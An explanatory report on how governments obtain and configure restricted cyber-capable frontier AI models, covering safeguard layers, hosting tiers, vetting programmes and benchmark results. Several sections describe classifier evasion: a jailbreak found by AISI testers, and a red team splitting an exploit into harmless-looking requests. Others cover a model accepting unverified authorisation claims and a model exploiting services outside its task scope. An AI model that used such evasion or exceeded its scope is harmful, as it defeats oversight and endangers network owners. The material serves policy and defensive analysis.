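# Government use of restricted frontier AI models for cyber defence

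## What a restricted model is and where a government can run it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Since April 2026, the strongest have been so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their makers either keep them from the public or release them with cyber safeguards, which limit what a model will do or who may use it. Governments want these models to defend their own networks, so each agency that obtains one must agree with the maker on which safeguards stay on and whose computers the model runs on.

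The US company Anthropic set the pattern on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered the model only to a selected group. As Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organisations were to use it to scan and secure their own code and open-source software. Anthropic would not release it publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such dangers, told Axios that other developers would have comparable models in six to 18 months.

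### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Attackers need both. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, but they can also use exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing. When Anthropic released its next models in June 2026, it acknowledged that queries that help a security professional could be dangerous if someone else made them. A request to find a way into a server can be worded identically whether it comes from the owner or an attacker.

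The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test how well models can carry out a cyber attack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute's April results, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

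In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, completed the network attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had succeeded three times, and with so few attempts some of the difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had got stuck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so on this one test a competitor matched the first Mythos checkpoint within weeks, far sooner than Graham's six months.

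The simulation is easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but would not say whether it could breach a well-defended one. These differences matter less to defenders, because staff testing their own network can give the model access and let it set off alarms.

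On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published. They were specifically worried that the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it is shrinking, which leaves less time to install a fix. They urged organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online and deal with software that no longer gets updates. They admitted that none of this advice was new. They also told defenders to use AI themselves. The statement records the shared judgement of six senior officials but contains no measurements to add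 to the test results.

### Where a company can restrict a model

An official who talks about "removing the safeguards" could mean any of half a dozen different changes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, surveyed many of these safeguards in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) and described the field as nascent.

The deepest way to restrict a model is to change its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. The Frontier Model Forum lists two ways a developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of them: filtering the training data, and "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. A change to the weights affects every conversation with that copy of the model, wherever it runs. This approach looks imprecise for cyber risk, because a model finds flaws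 using largely the same knowledge it needs to write good code.

Refusal training also changes the model's weights, but it trains the model to decline certain requests without removing its ability to carry them out. Because the refusal comes from the model itself, the developer has no setting that turns it off for one customer. Loosening it properly requires training the model again, which produces a second set of weights.

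System instructions are far easier to change because they are text, which an administrator can rewrite in minutes. The provider or the customer places them before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. An agency might use them to explain that its staff are authorised to test a particular network. This can lead the model to help with a borderline request it would otherwise refuse, but it will not reliably override refusal training. Models also sometimes depart from their system instructions, so these are a weak safeguard on their own.

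A classifier is a separate system that checks requests and answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5, the public model it launched in June 2026. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this and its other classifiers are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that some of the requests they catch are harmless. Removing a classifier lets through answers the model could already give, and the provider can do this for a single customer while keeping the protection for everyone else. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for all kinds of requests. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them in time.

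Under a trusted access scheme, a company gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked in the public version of its model. OpenAI's scheme, described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), uses automated identity checks for individuals and has higher tiers for people who prove that they work in cyber defence. Loosening the vetting gives more people access without changing the software.

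The last measure is monitoring, which acts after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Monitoring leaves the model's answers unchanged but gives the company a chance to notice misuse that the other measures missed. For this reason, OpenAI cautioned that its more permissive models may come with limits on "no-visibility" use, in which it keeps no record of what customers ask.

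### What "modified version" can mean

News reports and officials apply the phrase "modified version", or "government version", to products that have little in common.

Some restricted models have retrained weights. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a copy of GPT-5.4 that it had fine-tuned, or trained further for a narrower purpose. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less security work than GPT-5.4 and has added abilities, such as analysing compiled programs without their source code. At first, OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

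Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos 5, which it released alongside Fable 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, with the cyber safeguards lifted in Mythos. An evaluator's findings about the skill of one therefore apply to the other, but users can reach less of that skill in Fable. The distinction matters if a company changes its mind, because it can switch a classifier back on for a customer of its own service but can't change permissive weights it has already handed over.

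In other cases the model is the same and only the hosting changes. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026, and federal customers later got them through a service that meets US government rules for cloud computing, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Changing the hosting affects where an agency's data goes, but does not by itself make the model more likely to look for vulnerabilities when asked. A model described in a headline as a "government version" therefore does not necessarily have fewer safeguards. A supplier can also combine these changes, for instance by putting a retrained model on an isolated network with no classifier in front of it.

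### How an agency reaches a model

The word "access" is almost as vague. When the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, announced that the agency wanted access to every model on the market, Defense One pointed out that he might mean a service the company controls or a version inside a government environment. Government environments also differ greatly depending on whether they have any outside connection.

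The simplest option is the company's own service, where an analyst sends a request to computers that the company owns or rents and gets an answer back. The weights never leave the company's control, all its safeguards keep working, and a new version is available as soon as the company switches it on. But the agency has to send its data out, and it depends on a supplier that may have to cut it off. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House restricted the model's export, according to two unnamed sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

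An authorised government cloud keeps the data inside an environment that officials have checked. Providers often build a separate edition of a commercial product for government customers, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises commercial cloud services for federal use with unclassified data, calls this edition a "gov cloud". Its High baseline covers the most sensitive unclassified data, such as law enforcement and emergency services records.

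A FedRAMP authorisation means that the programme has assembled a provider's security evidence for agencies to examine. Before an agency uses the service, one of its own officials must still issue an authorisation to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough for a stated class of government data. In a proposal to change its labels, FedRAMP explained that its board had found that cloud companies often mistook a FedRAMP authorisation for an authorisation to operate, and that some agency security officers adopted services without reading the evidence. The new rules that FedRAMP previewed in May 2026, summarised in its *Changelog* (2026), use the term "certification" and replace the low, moderate and high labels with classes A to D. A class D service has promised agencies more evidence than a class B service, but FedRAMP warns that it is not necessarily more secure.

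The Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels, set out in the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is protected by law or government policy. Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. Users reach level 2 clouds over the provider's ordinary internet connection, but from level 4 upwards the traffic passes through a Pentagon-controlled access point. One company may sell clouds at every level. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has approval for its ordinary US regions at level 2, its government regions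 at levels 4 and 5, and a separate Secret Region at level 6.

Secret is the US classification for information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security. A cloud that holds Secret information must stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. Microsoft's Secret cloud connects directly to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, and is run by cleared US citizens, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Top Secret, the tier above, covers information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. It falls outside the impact levels, and DISA refers missions above Secret to separate Pentagon policies.

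Work at these tiers usually requires an enclave, a computing environment isolated from other networks, with its own rules on who and what may enter or leave. The strictest enclaves are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the internet or to less secure systems. A model can run there only if someone brings its weights inside, and this must be repeated for each new version, so the enclave's copy tends to lag behind the public one. The model keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but runs without classifiers unless someone installs them too. The company cannot monitor use live because the logs cannot leave the enclave, so any monitoring falls to the government. Running a model in an air-gapped enclave is therefore the kind of no-visibility use that OpenAI was wary of, but these enclaves are also where a government keeps the networks it most wants to defend.

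## Anthropic's Claude Gov, Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic had models running in classified environments at least ten months before it announced Mythos. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a line of models for US national security customers only. Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already used the models, and that only people in such classified environments could access them. The models can run at Top Secret level, according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). When it announced an agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic said that customers also use Claude on classified networks through Palantir, a US data analytics company.

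### What Claude Gov changes

Anthropic said its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security, and are better at interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

The lower refusal rate makes the model more useful to analysts who work with classified documents. A model trained to be careful with secrets may treat a document marked Secret as a leak and decline to summarise it. But the change is narrow, because a model that summarises classified reports can still refuse to write an exploit. The only improvement related to cyber security is in interpreting data. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Gov was better at finding or exploiting flaws.

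Anthropic didn't explain how it made these changes. Teaching a model a dialect through system instructions is hard, so Claude Gov probably has retrained weights. The company gave no figures for how much less the models refuse, though it said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

Whether a model will answer a request is also separate from whether the customer is allowed to make it. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits certain uses, and a contract can loosen such a policy for one customer without changing the model. The Claude Gov announcement suggests uses, from strategic planning to threat assessment, but lists no limits that Anthropic relaxed for these customers, so it doesn't establish what an agency may do with the model. The Pentagon later objected to usage limits rather than refusals.

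### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a much more mixed group through a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations: AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The "more than 40" organisations in the first news reports were in addition to these, so the programme began with about 50 members. Most of the named partners make software or equipment that other organisations depend on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, it protects every agency that installs the update, including those without Mythos.

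Anthropic's published list of partners includes no government agencies, although Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that US agencies were among the first participants. Anthropic said only that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to test compiled programs without the source code, secure individual computers and carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Members used the model through Anthropic's own service or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, none of which gave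 them the model's weights. They were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, almost all without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the widely used video tool FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The total is Anthropic's own figure, but outsiders can check these two flaws because the developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg have fixed them.

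On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) put the new total at about 200, though some reports gave it as 150. Tech Newsday reported that the new organisations came from 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SiliconANGLE also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency had received access.

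Anthropic set the security criteria that applicants had to meet. Organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic, a private company, was in effect deciding which power grids and hospitals got the best available tool for finding their own weaknesses.

By then, Anthropic said, members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Each flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said they expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

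### Unauthorised access in April 2026

Members of a private online group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than a month after its release to vetted users.

Stricter checks on applicants would not have stopped people who never applied. Keeping them out depends on the login security and staff of every organisation that handles access. Glasswing then quadrupled its membership in June, so Anthropic had to rely on many more organisations.

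A break-in of this kind is also more serious for a restricted model than for a public one, because an intruder in a trusted account can do everything that account can do. In April, Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it wanted before any public release, so the main protection was the limit on who could log in.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At the time of the June expansion, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. It said it had spent the past few months improving its classifiers. It soon had to suspend both models because of a US export directive, and has since restored them.

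Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its report on the models' tests and safeguards, allows a layer-by-layer comparison of the two. The models have the same weights, and so the same refusal training. Anthropic tested both on harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Mythos 5, without any outer safeguards, responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, did so 96.94% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos 5 will therefore still refuse most openly harmful requests, even though Anthropic describes its cyber safeguards as "lifted".

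System instructions depend on where people use the model. On Anthropic's consumer website, they raise Fable 5's harmless rate to 98.51%. Mythos 5 isn't available there. The 30-day data retention covers both models.

The main difference is in the classifiers. Fable 5's cyber protection works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity while it works, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks because attackers would use them to do widespread damage.

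The classifiers cover exploitation and most other steps of an attack, including work that could equally serve defence. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers these requests instead. Other classifiers screen for dangerous biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities or build competing models.

Mythos 5 can come with different safeguards, so an official who says that an agency "has Mythos 5" has not specified which ones are off. Glasswing members got the model with the cyber classifiers lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry classifiers lifted and the cyber classifiers still on.

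### What Anthropic measured with and without the classifiers

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off to find out what the underlying model could do. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and has to turn each into a working attack. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.4 of 16 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt and took full control in more than half of the cases. On the same test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

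The classifiers took an average of 27 turns to react, in attempts that could run to 300. A turn is one step in the exchange between the model and its tools, so a user can get a fair amount of work out of Fable 5 before the classifiers react. Because they eventually react so consistently, Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be about as good as Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks and published no separate cyber scores for it.

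In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models includes three of the same tests. In ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 reached 11.8 of 16 steps on average, up from 10.4 for Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, which leaves out some of the browser's usual defences, models try to turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into full exploits. In OSS-Fuzz, they look for unknown flaws in open-source programs and then try to exploit them.

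| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 52.4% | 98.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: share in which the model found a memory flaw | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model hijacked the program | 0 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 17 |

The restricted models have a much larger advantage in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Opus 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, found flaws as often as either of the newer Mythos models. An agency that mainly wants to find and fix bugs in its own source code may therefore lose little by using a less restricted model. Mythos would help most when the agency needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable, or when its red team, the authorised testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, has to imitate a skilled intruder.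 However, OSS-Fuzz is a single in-house test on open-source code, and results could differ on an agency's own software.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and found that they performed about as well as Mythos Preview. They completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, as the later Mythos Preview checkpoint had, but failed to complete "Cooling Tower". The institute also tried a new simulated network called "Doing Life", which adds some ordinary protections, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it, which is mildly encouraging for defenders, but they can't count on that lasting because Mythos 5 regularly reached step 21 of 23.

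### How well the classifiers resist attack

A classifier that flags 407 of 410 undisguised attempts might still fail against someone trying to deceive it. Testers at the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

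Anthropic's other evidence looks stronger but has limitations. In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers, and could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. Only 2,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, were against Fable 5 itself. In another test, an automated attacker that could go back and try again completed 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its normal safeguards.

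Testing of Fable 5.1 exposed a weakness that better classifiers may not fix. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on the model and could not get a complete exploit from it alone. But its testers split attacks into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a request for a fix and a test to check it. In four sessions, they produced a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. The requests to Fable 5.1 never revealed the target or the purpose. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would make the splitting less worrying. Even so, a classifier can assess only what it is given, which a patient user controls.

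### What changed with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

The two new models again share the same weights. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", whereas it had described Mythos 5's safeguards as lifted.

Fable 5.1's classifiers let anyone look for flaws in source code but still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect and attackers usually don't. This works for a company that checks its own product but suits a government agency less well, because much of what an agency runs is commercial software that arrives compiled. An agency that wants to check such software itself would need the restricted version or another model.

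Fable 5.1 also interrupts ordinary defensive work, such as patching known flaws and responding to an intrusion, much less often than Fable 5 did. When its cyber classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 still answers instead on most services, although Anthropic has since released better models.

Vetting matters more with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic found that it is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A user who says "I have permission to test this network" is more likely to get help, whether or not the claim is true. Anthropic still places the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, where people have to contribute to a large operation, but says it is getting closer to the upper tier, where a model could run the whole operation itself.

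Customers without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can also benefit from it through Claude Security, which uses the model to scan code and suggest fixes for a person to review. Anthropic offers this product to all its large business customers. In August, Anthropic had begun opening the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders through security companies and had set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

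### From partner list to application form

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced its partner list with three levels of trusted access, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can apply for each. Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers, and covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised break-ins, for up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access, the top level, is for up to 25 people who test the most critical systems, such as power grids and payments between banks. Glasswing members move to this level.

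The rules for Red Team Access set separate requirements for government red teams. They must name the team and its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. They must also provide one proof of skill, and either a professional certificate or a redacted test report is enough. A company's in-house red team must provide all this as well as evidence of the company's wider security programme, such as an independent audit. Anthropic appears to trust governments to have such a programme without asking for evidence.

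Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the top level of access. The rules make no exception for foreign applicants, so an allied country's agency would seemingly have to let the US government examine its request.

Many of the other conditions are meant to prevent the use of stolen or borrowed access, which vetting alone does not stop. The two higher levels require background checks, phishing-resistant logins and devices that the organisation controls. Only people on the team named in the application can join. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

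Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including mass data destruction, attacks that overload a service and damage to physical equipment. It also warns that classifiers may still block work it has approved. Customers therefore get a more limited model than the one Anthropic tested with all safeguards off, so the system cards may overstate what an approved red team can do with Mythos.

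The Mythos name is also becoming a poor guide to cyber capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* introduces another pair of models and compares models on CyScenarioBench, a cyber test. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary commercial line, scored 67.6% without its safeguards. All three are available under the verification programme, so an agency that insists on Mythos could end up with a less capable model than one that accepts Opus.

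### What is not public about the agencies' versions

Anthropic's system cards describe two configurations of each model, one for the public and one for vetted users, and do not list a separate government edition. It is unclear whether an agency with Mythos gets the same version as a bank in Glasswing. A federal e-mail mentioned a modified Mythos for US civilian agencies, but the modification could be any of the changes described earlier.

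Even less is known about Claude Gov. Anthropic did not identify the underlying model in the announcement, or explain in its Mythos documents whether Claude Gov has gained any of the newer models' cyber skills. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without any safeguards, for testing. It has not said whether any agency has received one.

The verification programme covers Anthropic's own services and commercial clouds, but does not list any classified environments. An agency that wants to use Mythos in one would presumably need a separate contract, and the public has no way to know which prohibitions on use that contract would keep.

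It is equally unclear how much of this use Anthropic can monitor. Members of the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data, but exempt organisations can use the models for internal work without any retention. Anthropic does not publish a list of these organisations. In the Mythos 5 system card, it considered the risk that the model might undermine decisions inside a government. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection, because it can see much less at third parties than within the company. It expected officials using the model to notice if the recommendations became clumsy or inexplicable.

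## OpenAI's Daybreak programme and its government service

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting scheme for cyber defenders, in February 2026, eight months before Anthropic replaced its partner list with an application form. The original rules prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malicious software, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI also offered $10 million in usage credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

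In April, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI began expanding its scheme for verified users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who gets to use them. The scheme later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cyber security products. Since August it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for developing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks. According to OpenAI, NATO and several European cyber agencies use Daybreak.

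### Looser classifiers and retrained models

OpenAI sometimes gives vetted defenders the public model with looser classifiers, and sometimes a separate model retrained to refuse less. GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April, was a retrained model. In May, OpenAI offered both options for GPT-5.5, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Most approved users got the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier blocks, while a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained mainly to be more permissive.

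OpenAI did not expect the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The full version followed in June. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. ExploitGym tests how well models turn known flaws into working exploits. Some of the gain could come from the model refusing fewer tasks rather than being more skilled.

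In August, OpenAI compared the effects of removing safeguards and retraining by giving several model versions a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests. It completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the classifiers and other system-level safeguards around the model. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, a retrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.0%.

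Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. An agency that asks for a model without guardrails and gets Blue may be disappointed. However, OpenAI wrote the test and limited it to advanced work, so the rates do not show how often a model refuses defenders' everyday requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the retrained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on some tests. With Blue, it did better on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on that test by writing shorter reports. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

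### One request in three versions

In an example from OpenAI's May announcement, a user wants to check that a fix for a published flaw works. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, is in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and lets an attacker run code on the server. The user asks GPT-5.5 for a documented proof of concept, which is a small working exploit.

The public version either flags the chat as a possible cyber security risk or declines to write the exploit. If it declines, it offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions or rules for spotting attacks in logs. The vetted version of GPT-5.5 writes a deliberately vulnerable test server, an exploit for it and instructions.

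The user then asks for a test that uses the exploit on a live server to run a harmless command that prints operating system details. The vetted GPT-5.5 declines and offers to plan a check without an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program that looks for vulnerable parts of the target, tries the exploit and saves the output. In the published example, it reports a successful run against the local test server.

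Neither request includes evidence that the user has permission to attack the server. OpenAI relies on its vetting of the account and on the user's promise to test only authorised systems.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

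Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reported these results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what the public could get from it.

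For the public version, OpenAI strengthened both the refusal training and the outer safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security.

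An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities included the US government, but did not name any agencies. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. By late November, OpenAI's published rules reduced Astra's refusals for Blue users only if their organisation was also approved for Red.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
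|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

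To get Astra to write a proof of concept like the one above, a security team would probably need approval for Red. An administrator would then have to enable Daybreak for the right people or project, and the analyst would have to switch it on for the request, because it is off by default. Even then, the monitor could interrupt the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, which connects a customer's own software to the model, the task stops.

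OpenAI does not say whether "reduced refusals" on Astra means looser classifiers or different weights. Looser classifiers seem more likely, because Blue uses them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the November releases changed

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a version of Astra trained to find flaws, prove that they are exploitable and help fix them. It too is at the Critical level. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI was using a new version of the test by August, so these scores are not comparable with those from June. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse, which suggests that the extra training improved its skill.

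OpenAI used the model to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,300 per flaw.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that the user sets. In a test that gave it the chance to exploit a service outside its task, it left the service alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in every run with them. An agency that runs the model thousands of times without those instructions could still see a few failures.

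GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). But the rules for defenders became stricter. Even users whose organisation is already approved for Red must switch it on to get fewer refusals from the GPT-6.2 models. Defenders who have only Blue must now choose between OpenAI's newest models and older ones that refuse less.

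### Who gets in and what OpenAI records

Governments use a separate application form from companies and individuals. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities, their planned work and the account they will use. It then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could contribute to cyber security more widely. Its public guidance has no equivalent of Anthropic's list of documents for government red teams, so an agency can't easily tell in advance whether it will qualify.

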